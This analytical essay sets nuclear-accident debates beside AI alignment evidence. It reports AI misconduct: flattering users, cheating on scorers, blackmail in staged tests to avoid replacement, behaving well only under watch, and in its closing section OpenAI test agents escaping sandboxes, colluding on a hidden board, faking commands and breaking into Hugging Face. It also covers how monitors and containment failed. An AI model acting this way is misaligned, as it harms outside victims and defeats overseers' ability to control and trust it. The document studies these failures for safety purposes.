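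Ramana's comparison gives good reason to doubt the claim but doesn't refute it, since none of the five was an AP1000. To confirm the claim, AP1000s would have to run for about 6 million reactor-years without a melt. The IAEA's *Age Distribution* (2026) lists 417 reactors of all types in operation, and a fleet of that size would need more than 14,000 years to run for that many reactor-years. A refutation could come much sooner, because if the claim were true, there would be only about a 0.05 per cent chance of a melt in the first thousand reactor-years.

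The NRC had advised caution about calculated rates below one in 100,000, a threshold twenty times the AP1000 figure. When its analysts re-examined five American plants after 1975, they found that experience had revealed failures the Rasmussen study had not fully recognised, such as leaking pump seals and single causes that disable several systems. It had also revealed new ways to rescue a reactor in trouble.

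Weinberg thought the public had a right to help decide trans-scientific questions, and that the scientist's first duty was to say where the science ended. He also noticed that engineers can sometimes make such a question less important. By 1972 they could build reactors that emitted at most a hundredth of the radiation the old limit permitted, so knowing whether that limit was safe mattered less.

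### Perrow, the high-reliability school and Sagan

Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) gave a reason to expect accidents that no fault tree contains. He classified technologies by their complexity and coupling. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not intend and the operators cannot see. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another so fast, and with so little slack, that people cannot stop a failure from spreading. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so problems in one department rarely disrupt the others. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled.

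Perrow argued that any system that is both complex and tightly coupled will eventually have a serious accident, however hard its managers try to prevent one. He called such accidents normal because they follow from how the system is built, even if they are rare. Extra safety devices may not help, since each adds parts that can interact with the others. Complexity also requires people on the spot to use their judgement, which conflicts with the need under tight coupling for everyone to follow a drill without hesitation. He concluded that society should give up nuclear power.

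Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues at Berkeley studied organisations that seemed to do what Perrow thought impossible. They observed air traffic controllers, the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California and American aircraft carriers, where jets land on a crowded deck among fuel and bombs and much of the crew is new each year. Serious accidents were rare, which the researchers attributed to leaders who put safety first, overlapping checks, constant training, and authority that shifts with the situation. A carrier's crew follows strict rank in routine work, but even the most junior sailor on deck can stop a landing. If an organisation can switch between central rules and local judgement, Perrow's conflicting demands are less of an obstacle than he thought.

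Probably no accident record could settle the dispute between Perrow and the Berkeley group. Perrow could say after a decade without an accident that it had not happened yet, while the Berkeley group could respond to an accident by saying that the organisation had not been a highly reliable one.

The political scientist Scott Sagan looked for a better test in the records of American nuclear weapons. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he treated them as a hard case for Perrow's theory, because no weapon had ever exploded by accident. He found many close calls in the archives. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring instead set off the alarm for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway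 to stop them.

Some of the safeguards created dangers of their own. The Air Force kept a bomber over the early-warning radar base at Thule in Greenland so that commanders could tell a Soviet attack from a broken communications line. In 1968 one of these bombers, carrying nuclear weapons, crashed near the base. If the crash had destroyed the radar, commanders might have mistaken the accident for an attack.

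Sagan concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow, partly because the organisations had often played down their close calls instead of learning from them. La Porte protested that Sagan had attacked a straw man, because the Berkeley group had described how some organisations avoid accidents and had never promised that they always would. The close calls also fit both theories. Faulty wiring nearly launched the fighters, as Perrow would expect, but a quick-thinking officer stopped them, which fits the Berkeley group's account. Sagan showed that a clean record did not mean the system had worked as designed, but he could not show how near it had come to a nuclear explosion.

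### Three accidents, several readings

At Three Mile Island a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel indicated only that the valve had received the signal to close. A gauge led the operators to believe the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Perrow treated the accident as a textbook case of several small faults combining in a way the operators could not have understood at the time.

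The high-reliability school could answer that somebody should have understood it. Eighteen months earlier, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, the same kind of valve had stuck and operators had made the same mistake, but nobody had passed the lesson on to the plant in Pennsylvania. Supporters of layered defences point out that the containment held. According to the World Nuclear Association, the melted fuel got only 15 millimetres into the steel vessel before it solidified, and the accident harmed nobody's health. All these accounts fit the facts, and each supports a different policy.

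The explosion at Chernobyl killed two people at first, and radiation killed 28 more within three months. Operators had switched off safety systems for a test, and the reactor was of a type whose power could surge as its cooling water boiled. In 1986 the Soviet authorities mainly blamed the operators, but by 1992 the IAEA's safety advisers put much more weight on the design. Western engineers could fairly say that their reactors lose power when the water boils and have containment buildings, which Chernobyl lacked. But Soviet engineers had made the same mistake about containment with another design. Weinberg reported in 1972 that they had left it off their pressurised-water reactors because they considered the accident that would require it incredible, though they had recently changed their minds about that type.

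At Fukushima, an earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and the tsunami then flooded most of its emergency generators. Three cores melted. Perrow had been right that layers of safety can fail together, but the accident did not need the obscure interactions he wrote about, because it is easy to foresee that seawater will disable a generator in a basement. The accident fits the high-reliability view somewhat better. The Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake, but another company had built it on higher ground, and its reactors shut down safely. The World Nuclear Association stresses that radiation killed nobody, but concedes that the accident refuted the hope that no Western design could release much radioactivity after a core melted.

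The Fukushima accident turned some people against nuclear power and others in favour of it. Angela Merkel, the German chancellor and a physicist by training, had extended the lives of her country's reactors in 2010. After the accident she decided to close them all by 2022, because it had happened in a country as technically advanced as Japan. George Monbiot, a British environmental journalist, announced within two weeks of the accident that it had persuaded him to support nuclear power. His reason was that a huge earthquake and tsunami had struck an old plant with poor defences, yet as far as he knew nobody had received a lethal dose of radiation.

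### Repairs and rules

Engineers and regulators found it easier to agree on repairs. After Three Mile Island, American plants trained their operators on simulators and redesigned control rooms so that the instruments showed the reactor's condition more accurately. Thirty years later, the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *Three Mile Island looking back on 30 years of lessons learned* still attributed the accident to both equipment failure and operators' shortcomings.

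The Fukushima accident led US senators and regulators to re-examine backup power at American reactors. Gregory Jaczko, then chair of the NRC, told senators that the agency had always assumed "a single incident at a single reactor", according to The Nation's *Cold Comfort at Senate Nuclear Safety Hearing*. A witness told the Senate Energy Committee that American reactors, too, could cool their cores through only a fairly short blackout. Staff of Edward Markey, a congressional critic of the NRC, found at least 69 reports of emergency generators out of action at 33 American plants over eight years. In 2012 the NRC ordered plants to keep portable pumps and generators that could serve every reactor on a site.

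People could see that a panel should show whether a valve has really closed without knowing the accident rate or choosing between Perrow and La Porte. It is much harder to establish whether the repairs have made accidents rarer. No commercial reactor has melted down in the fifteen years since Fukushima, a period of roughly 6,500 reactor-years. If the old rate of one accident per 6,700 reactor-years still held, there would be a 38 per cent chance of no accidents in that period. Today's fleet would have to run without an accident until about 2059 to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that the rate had fallen.

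In May 2025 President Trump ordered the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to rewrite its rules, with proposals due by February 2026 and final versions by November 2026. The order gives the NRC at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor's licence. It also requires the NRC to reconsider the assumption that harm is proportional to radiation dose, even at very low doses, and the requirement based on it to keep exposures as low as reasonably achievable.

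Weinberg said that an experiment to settle this question would need 8 billion mice. He mentioned evidence that the effects of X-rays shrink faster than the dose does, which would support the order, but he called it suggestive and not definitive. Someone who fears a shortage of clean electricity can reasonably accept more uncertainty about small doses than someone who lives beside a reactor. Weinberg thought that politics should decide such matters once scientists had admitted what they did not know. The order instead declares that the old assumption lacks a sound scientific basis, which presents a choice about how much risk to accept as the correction of an error.

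## Whether good behaviour in use shows that training worked

Unlike a reactor, an AI model might behave differently when someone is watching. There is also more behaviour to observe, because people use chatbots all day, while meltdowns are rare. Some researchers take several years of mostly helpful behaviour as evidence that training has given the models good aims. Others suspect that training has only taught the models to behave well where people look.

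OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models in ChatGPT. Engineers start with a model that has learned to predict text, and train it further on examples of good answers written by people or by other models. In the last stage, called reinforcement learning, they give the model prompts, score its answers, and adjust it to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several signals, including whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe, whether it follows the company's written rules and whether users like it. When the score comes from people's judgements, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

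A judge can reward only what they notice, so a false answer earns a high score like an honest one if the judge misses the error. The two camps disagree about how much of a trained model's apparent good behaviour consists of faults the judge missed.

### Wentworth's argument

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), John Wentworth starts from how engineers usually work, which is to try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. He argues that if this loop works for AI alignment, humanity probably survives, because people will see the problems and deal with them. AI therefore kills everyone mostly in cases where the loop fails, and he concludes that people who want to reduce the risk should concentrate on those cases.

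Two ways the loop could fail were already well known. Abilities might jump so suddenly that developers have to get the first dangerous system right on the first try, or a model might behave well to deceive its makers. Wentworth thinks some less dramatic failures are more robust, starting with hidden problems. He imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers fix some bugs but also stop the program from reporting errors, so the dashboard improves while customers' problems go undetected.

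Wentworth thinks RLHF likewise fixes some faults and makes the rest harder to see, which is why he calls it "uniquely terrible" among alignment methods. This can happen even if the model isn't clever or deceitful, because people regularly overlook certain kinds of mistake, and training on their approval favours answers whose mistakes are of those kinds.

Testing also fails when nobody knows what to look for. In another of Wentworth's examples, an AI designs a cheap fusion generator that works as requested, but nobody thinks to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. Running the generator would not reveal this risk. Similarly, leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and its harm became visible only after decades of large-scale use.

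His last reason, borrowed from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is that some goals are hard to measure. A campaigner can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because votes are easy to count. Trial and error is less useful for learning how to help Bob work out whether he should vote for Alice, because no count shows whether the help succeeded. If developers train a model on whatever they can count, it may learn to persuade people when the developers wanted it to advise them.

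Companies hide problems from themselves all the time, and humanity has survived. Wentworth replies that it survived only because humans were hard to wipe out with twentieth-century abilities.

### Whether iteration must either work or fail

A commenter on the essay objected that Wentworth had set up a false choice between worlds where iteration works and worlds where it fails. Iteration could instead work to varying degrees, with some threshold that humanity has to reach. RLHF might fix more problems than it hides and so get developers past it, although RLHF would eventually stop helping if the threshold were too high.

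Wentworth answered that the easy part of iteration happens anyway, because customers complain about faults and companies want to keep their customers. He argued that extra research on RLHF would matter only if companies' ordinary work fell just short of what was needed, which he thought was too rare to bother with. He also put the chance of iteration failing for artificial general intelligence close to 1.

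The commenter seems right about the logic. Wentworth's conclusion depends on how many cases lie near the threshold, and his analogies show how iteration could fail but not how often it would. His point about customers is stronger, but it applies only to faults that customers can recognise.

Christiano is less pessimistic than Wentworth's use of him suggests. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone unless its makers align it on the first critical attempt. Christiano agrees that people must succeed on that attempt, but thinks they can learn from experiments and failures before it.

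In 2022, researchers already had small-scale models of alignment failures to study, and they could set standards, which nobody could yet meet, for understanding a model's internal workings. But Christiano also expected companies to be able to build valuable products without solving alignment. They would therefore not have to solve it until it was too late, and they would get no clear indication of which of their experiments resembled the real problem. He thought this made the institutional problem vastly harder and the scientific one only somewhat harder. On this view, useful evidence is available before the critical attempt, but a company can ignore it and still sell its product.

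### When iteration could succeed

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) tests Wentworth's argument on an imagined AI called Yunna. She is roughly as capable as a thousand fast-thinking people with IQs of 150, and she reasons in language that people can read. Her makers trained her to be corrigible, meaning to accept correction and shutdown, but their examples contained mistakes, so she learned a slightly wrong version. Specialists study her internal workings and set traps that tempt her to misbehave. The essay's question is whether her makers could gradually correct the remaining flaws.

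Its author puts the chance of disaster at 25 per cent from a sudden jump in ability, 50 per cent from deception or hidden problems, and 70 per cent from confusion about what corrigibility really requires. If these risks are independent, the chance of escaping all three is about 11 per cent:

0.75 × 0.50 × 0.30 ≈ 0.11

The author presents the figures as tentative. If the disasters tended to happen together, the chance of escaping all of them would be higher, up to 30 per cent. Neither the author nor Wentworth would recommend the attempt, so they disagree only about whether it is bound to fail.

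In a comment on the essay, Wentworth objected that training could select for answers that sound as if Yunna had searched her own mind for bad motives, without selecting for the search itself. The author replied with the example of a student who passes algebra tests. Each pass is some evidence that the student understands algebra. The student may only have memorised a few tricks, but harder questions and essays can make that less and less likely. Wentworth answered that people who measure one thing as a stand-in for another are usually mistaken about how the two are related. He thought that someone who sees Yunna act corrigibly could easily draw the wrong conclusion about her aims and would do better to ignore the observation.

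Wentworth has found a weakness in many tests, but that does not justify ignoring all behaviour. Some observations are much more likely if a model's aims are sound than if they are not, and researchers can try to design tests that could produce them.

### What a good year is worth

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model with sound aims has a 95 per cent chance of getting through a year of use without a serious visible fault. A model that behaves well only when people check it has a 90 per cent chance, because its makers have trained away the faults that people see. The likelihood ratio for a year without such a fault is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Someone who began that year at even odds should end it about 51 per cent confident that the model's aims are sound.

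Suppose researchers observe the model in a situation it cannot recognise as a check, and it behaves well. If a model with sound aims has a 95 per cent chance of doing so and a model that behaves well only under checks has a 30 per cent chance, the likelihood ratio is about 3.2. That raises the probability of sound aims from 50 to 76 per cent. It would take more than 21 independent quiet years to have the same effect.

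Failures are harder to interpret because of a third possibility, that the model's aims are broadly sound except for one training mistake, which its developer can find and repair. The table gives all three hypotheses the same starting probability. It uses an invented figure of 12 per cent for the chance that a model with a fixable mistake shows a serious fault within a year.

| Hypothesis | Before the fault | Chance of a fault | After the fault |
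|---|---|---|---|
| Sound aims | 33% | 5% | 19% |
| Good behaviour only when checked | 33% | 10% | 37% |
| Fixable mistake in training | 33% | 12% | 44% |

One fault has made two rival explanations more probable, so both people who distrust training and people who trust developers to repair the faults they find can cite it as support. It has made only the claim that the model was fine all along less probable.

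After a repair, researchers can look for related faults in situations it did not cover, which gives evidence on whether it cured the problem or only taught the model to behave under checks. If the odds in favour of a cure start at 1.2 to 1, and the chance of finding no related faults is 90 per cent after a cure but 30 per cent otherwise, then finding none raises the odds to 3.6 to 1, or a 78 per cent probability of a cure. Checking for the original fault where the developer first saw it would tell researchers much less, whatever the result.

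### The flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The updated model began to flatter people, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. This tendency to please is called sycophancy. OpenAI recognised that it could harm people who relied on ChatGPT for emotional support or advice about their mental health.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked good individually. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, so their ratings probably made the problem worse.

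OpenAI's automatic tests of the new version looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, even though its own rules discouraged sycophancy and its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Managers chose to launch the model based on the favourable figures, despite the testers' unease.

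The update reached everyone on Friday 25 April. OpenAI watched early use and users' comments over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

People who favour learning from deployment can point out that a fault the tests had missed came to light within days, and that OpenAI could undo it. OpenAI draws much the same lesson, writing that its tests would not catch everything and that real use helps it spot subtle problems. It also promised to treat bad behaviour as a reason to stop a launch. Previously, the safety tests that could stop a launch had mostly covered harm by malicious users.

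Wentworth's supporters can trace the problem to OpenAI rewarding the model partly for pleasing users and then testing it partly by asking whether users were pleased. A model that had learned to flatter would pass that test by flattering users. This resembles the executive's dashboard, and it suggests that milder flattery might have stayed in the product unnoticed.

The episode fits his account of the cause better than his prediction that such faults give no warning. Testers noticed something, and users noticed much more. But flattery this crude is easy to recognise, so its quick discovery is little evidence about how many subtler faults remain.

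### Tests built from real traffic

OpenAI has since tried to find faults before launch by using people's past conversations with its models. Its researchers published early work on the idea in 2025, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a larger trial. Researchers take a recent conversation, remove the old model's last answer and have the new model replace it. They search the new answers for faults and count how often each kind occurs to predict how often it will occur in use. After the launch, they can compare the prediction with what happened.

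They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after removing identifying details. Before GPT-5.4 Thinking was released, they recorded predictions of how often it would show 20 kinds of bad behaviour. Across all the models they studied, the typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so for a fault that occurred 10 times in 100,000 answers, they might have predicted about 7 or 15. The worst errors were roughly ten times as large.

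The method would also have caught a new fault in GPT-5.1, which sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. This was the only new kind of misaligned behaviour the researchers identified in the period. But the finding is retrospective, and one case cannot show how often the method would catch new faults.

Another advantage of real conversations is that models seldom mistake them for tests. When researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real conversations, it labelled 5.1 per cent of the simulated conversations and 5.4 per cent of the real ones as tests. It recognised some traditional tests almost every time. A model that behaves well only in obvious tests should therefore behave worse in the simulation than in those tests, which makes the simulation more like the informative observation in the example above.

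However, OpenAI does not expect the method to measure faults that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A fault that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of a million. The search for faults also relies partly on reading the model's written reasoning, so it would miss more if future models' reasoning were harder to read. A more capable model may also attract new uses that do not appear in old conversations.

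Agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools, are harder to simulate because their actions change the systems around them. OpenAI replayed 120,000 of its employees' sessions with coding agents and had another model imitate the tools. When the imitating model had enough information about the original session, a model could hardly distinguish the imitated tools from the real ones. In this test, the newer GPT-5.5 behaved worse than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

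Outsiders can use a rougher version of this method. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replaced OpenAI's private conversations with about 100,000 that people had agreed to publish in 2023 and 2024. The predictions were typically within a factor of three of the true rates. For the six kinds of fault most connected with agents' work, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the others. Outsiders can therefore check a good deal of a chatbot's ordinary behaviour but much less of an agent's, and only OpenAI could confirm how accurate their estimates were.

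### Anthropic's risk ratings

Anthropic uses evidence of this kind to rate each major model's alignment risk, the danger from a model that acts on bad aims of its own. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists "experience with prior models" among the grounds for its expectations about sabotage. This reasoning assumes that a new model will behave like its predecessors, but it may have learned something they had not.

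Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". In July it released Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties and notes that the more capable Fable 5 had posed very low risk. Zvi's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) quotes the full verdict on Opus 5 as "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview".

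A model's risk rating can rise even as its behaviour improves. A published summary of the report on Mythos Preview, *Section 4a*, states that Anthropic considered it the best-aligned model it had released and also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment risk. A more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves. For example, if misbehaviour became half as common but three times as harmful, the expected harm would rise by half.

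Anthropic attaches no number to "very low", which makes the rating hard to test. Neighbouring ratings are also close enough for Anthropic's own staff to confuse them. In June Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its report on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which had given the alignment risk as "low" instead of the "very low" in the body of the report. A year without sabotage would fit either rating. The ratings would be easier to check if Anthropic stated beforehand what rate of misbehaviour, in which kinds of work, would make it choose a higher one.

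### Leike and Hubinger

Two alignment researchers at Anthropic have published interpretations of the record, about two months apart. Jan Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026) is the more hopeful. He had grown nervous during 2025 because models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning cheated on programming tests, lied and, in staged scenarios, were mostly willing to blackmail people to avoid being replaced. He wrote an internal memo about this, which he now says "didn't age well".

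He changed his mind because of automated audits. In these audits, one AI model invents a scenario and tries to get the model under test to misbehave, and another model judges the result. Between May and November 2025, Anthropic's models improved a great deal on this measure, and OpenAI's and Google's improved too. Fairly simple additions to the training data were enough to nearly eliminate blackmail and similar behaviour, starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

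That last result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because both camps expect a low score when a company trains a model against a kind of misbehaviour and then tests for it. Leike also reports a more informative result from Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic found that one set of training data was making the model better at recognising tests, and removed it. The final model recognised tests much less often and also misbehaved much less. If its good behaviour had depended on recognising tests, it should have misbehaved more. Outsiders cannot verify Anthropic's account, and Leike says he cannot speak for other companies' models.

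It is also unclear what the audits measure. Sheahan and Carroll had a model look for any misaligned behaviour in answers to 10,000 of their public prompts, and compared the resulting ranking with Leike's chart. For the eleven models that appeared in both, the two methods agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. They may agree because everyday conversations reveal something about how a model would act when the stakes are high. Or the audit scores may mostly reflect everyday faults, such as inventing facts or agreeing too readily, in which case better scores are less reassuring about sabotage. Sheahan and Carroll do not know which explanation is right.

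In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger calls most current models "pretty well aligned", but he worries because developers have so far met only the easy versions of the problem. People can still read what a model did and judge whether it was wrong. The misaligned models that researchers have found were also easy to catch because they wrote their bad intentions into their reasoning.

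In early 2024, Hubinger estimated the chance of catastrophe from three ways a model might come to have bad aims: 5 to 10 per cent from learning to predict text, 10 to 15 per cent from reinforcement learning that accidentally brings out a bad character, and 20 to 25 per cent from training on long tasks in the real world. By late 2025, much larger text predictors had shown no sign of developing aims of their own, so he lowered the first estimate to between 1 and 5 per cent. He is one of the few people in this dispute who have changed a stated estimate in response to later evidence.

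Hubinger did not lower his estimate of the largest risk. A company might train a model to run a business for years, which would reward it for gathering money and influence. With enough such training, the model might become an agent with lasting goals of its own. It would then have a reason to appear aligned, so that its developer would leave those goals alone. Once it did this well, further training on results would no longer correct it. Hubinger argued that companies had done too little training of this kind for the record to provide much evidence about the risk, though he saw them moving towards it.

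Leike accepts that the hard part is unsolved. He describes present work as alignment "on easy mode", because people can still understand what models write. He is more hopeful about the next step. He thinks people only have to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do the rest, including aligning a superintelligence. He expects them to be able to read that model's work. Hubinger supports the same plan but thinks people may have to solve some of the hard problems before they can trust such a model.

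A reader who commented on Leike's essay argued that science corrects itself because different researchers make different mistakes. If copies of one model do most of the research, they may all make the same subtle mistake, and a thousand copies checking one another would catch few mistakes that a single copy would miss.

Leike wrote before the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, and before OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks. Neither case involved an Anthropic model. He had also warned that progress so far was no guarantee. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes his remark that being solvable does not make a problem solved. It also cites Ryan Greenblatt, who studies how to get safe work from untrusted models. Greenblatt thinks the existential risk from misalignment depends heavily on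 effort, and that international coordination and large investment in safety could reduce it to 7 per cent.

Hubinger wants researchers to deliberately train a small number of models to be misaligned, so that they can learn about the hard cases early. Because the researchers would know that these models are misaligned, they could test which methods detect it. This resembles the polyoma experiment, in which Rowe and Martin gave the feared accident a good chance of happening under controlled conditions. Hubinger hopes mainly for methods that examine a model's internal workings, because a more capable model may get better at acting well in tests without getting better at not thinking about the tests. If developers start training models on years-long tasks, good behaviour alone should not reassure him, since his theory predicts it. He should be reassured if researchers find no trace of concealment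 inside the model using a method that has already exposed the deliberately misaligned ones.

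## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which distributes AI models. Nobody had told them to attack it. Within days, people were citing the incident as a reason to change how developers train models, to contain models better, to stop building more capable ones, or to regulate AI companies like any other careless business.

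The agents were taking a test and were not part of a released product. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company wanted to measure how well several models could exploit software flaws, so it ran them without many of the safeguards it applies to its products. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. People on all sides still treat the incident as experience, because nobody staged the misconduct and the victim was a real company. By contrast, researchers had set up the temptation in the blackmail scenarios that worried Leike.

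### What the agents did

OpenAI runs its agents in sandboxes, which are virtual computers that limit what a program can reach. In this test each agent was supposed to work alone and without the internet. But the agents shared a service that supplied them with software, and they found they could use it to leave messages for one another and to get online. Agents had first done this during training in May. In early July their activity overloaded the service, and OpenAI rebuilt it with tighter controls. On 8 July, the day the rebuilt service was ready, agents found another way onto the internet and started a new message board.

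Each task asked an agent to exploit a particular flaw in a program and bring back a hidden piece of data as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

OpenAI also let in outside investigators from METR, a research group that tests AI agents, and Redwood Research, where Ryan Greenblatt works. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the main board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They divided the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

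The agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden data without completing the tasks. But a paper they had read about the test led them to believe that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the data. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI had first reported that the agents were looking for the answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how the data had been obtained, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

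Many agents recognised that the attack was wrong and outside their task. OpenAI describes one that stopped because of such doubts, then resumed when another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Others refused and left the board. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never found the board. But of 533 agents that had been on it for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in.

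The agents gained control of some of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July and disclosed the attack three days later, without knowing who was behind it. The agents then took over a research cluster on OpenAI's own network. OpenAI's security alarm went off on 19 July, and the company connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack the next day.

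### What the investigators could check

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They read messages from the board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and they spoke with nine researchers. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them about $400,000 worth of free computing. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted.

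The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. Sol made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. It was also one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack, and the investigators cannot rule out that it misled them. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained commands that agents had faked, apparently to test, on a small scale, a way to fool the scorer.

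The agreement with OpenAI excluded how training had produced the behaviour and how well the company's safeguards worked. Outsiders could confirm what the agents did and much of what the agents wrote about their reasons, but they have to rely on OpenAI's account of training and containment, the two causes that people argue about most.

### Training and containment

The best-known interpretations date from July, before either report came out, so the reports are a reasonable test of them. Zvi, in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, blamed reinforcement learning, which rewards cheating when the scorer misses it. He expects models trained this way to keep breaking out as they become more capable, so he thinks a stronger sandbox only delays the next escape. He also thinks nobody yet knows how to fix the training. He cites tests by Britain's AISI in which Claude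 Mythos Preview tried to cheat 7.8 per cent of the time and Sol 12.6 per cent, which suggests that the problem extends beyond OpenAI.

OpenAI's own review gives this reading its best support. During a training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks and sent one another unauthorised messages. Training then reinforced the probing. One agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software broke into the original, copied it and received a high reward.

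Some forecasters had predicted something similar. The scenario *AI 2027* expected that training on complex tasks would give models goals based on succeeding at them, as the blogger Scott Alexander recalls in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*. The incident counts against the view, held by others, that language models have no goals and only imitate people. But a simple drive to succeed at the current task does not explain why agents would risk their own scores for the group. OpenAI suspects that it had trained agents to work in teams and that they kept doing so on tasks they should have done alone. That would also be a fault in training, but it would need a different fix.

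OpenAI could greatly reduce the behaviour without retraining, which is the finding that fits Zvi's reading worst. After the incident it built a test of how often a model attacks the systems around it. Adding the standing instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT could make such attacks more than a hundred times rarer. Zvi can answer that even a reduction of that size may not be enough, since a single agent started the main message board. If one agent in 20 attempted an attack without these measures (an invented rate), a hundredfold reduction would bring the rate to one in 2,000, and a test with 20,000 agents would still produce about ten attempts.

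Many security specialists blamed the containment. Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits called the incident "a containment failure with the safeties turned off" (Klonick, 2026, *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*). Jake Williams of IANS Research argued that a developer who reports a sandbox escape is admitting that they built the sandbox badly.

They have good evidence. OpenAI has other models that read an agent's written reasoning and flag misconduct, but it had not run them on this test. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI has since used lessons from the incident to improve how well its monitoring detects this kind of behaviour. Still, agents wrote openly about attacking another company, so even a fairly crude monitor would probably have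 caught some of them.

This reading less easily explains why repairs kept failing. OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand, and the agents got out through flaws that nobody had known about. They got out again on the day OpenAI finished rebuilding the shared service. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Guido's supporters could reply that OpenAI never tried complete isolation, with no shared services. Zvi calls that a fair point but thinks complete isolation would be remarkably expensive, given how companies run such models.

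### Capability and hype

Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, took the incident as a warning not to make AI systems smarter. He told the Associated Press that this would probably require countries to cooperate. In his view, better training and containment do not remove the danger, because a more capable model will find another gap.

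The attack required a high level of skill, which supports his view. The agents also worked together to reach milestones that Wijk and colleagues think an agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, even if it ran for a long time. OpenAI expects many other models to reach comparable abilities soon, including open models that their developers cannot monitor.

The main model was about the same size as Sol, which OpenAI had already released to the public. OpenAI called it the "highly-persistent internal model" in the investigation, and a developer might be able to train away persistence at impossible tasks without making a model less capable. Sol made up only about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack, but outsiders do not know how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched, so they cannot tell whether Sol was less inclined to take part. The incident is good evidence that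 capable models need better control, but much weaker evidence that developers cannot achieve it.

Kate Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University, thinks OpenAI is an ordinary company that cut corners and then described its failure in a way that advertised its product. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may be drawn to a model capable enough to hack a company by accident. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that investors treat OpenAI's stories about danger as evidence of power. He saw no cause for panic, since the same abilities help defenders. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, called the disclosure "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second", according to Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*.

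The strongest evidence for Klonick's reading came out after she wrote. One of OpenAI's teams had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with the overloaded service in July did not realise how significant this was. Organisations make this mistake with other technologies too. Before the Three Mile Island accident, nobody passed on the lesson of the stuck valve in Ohio.

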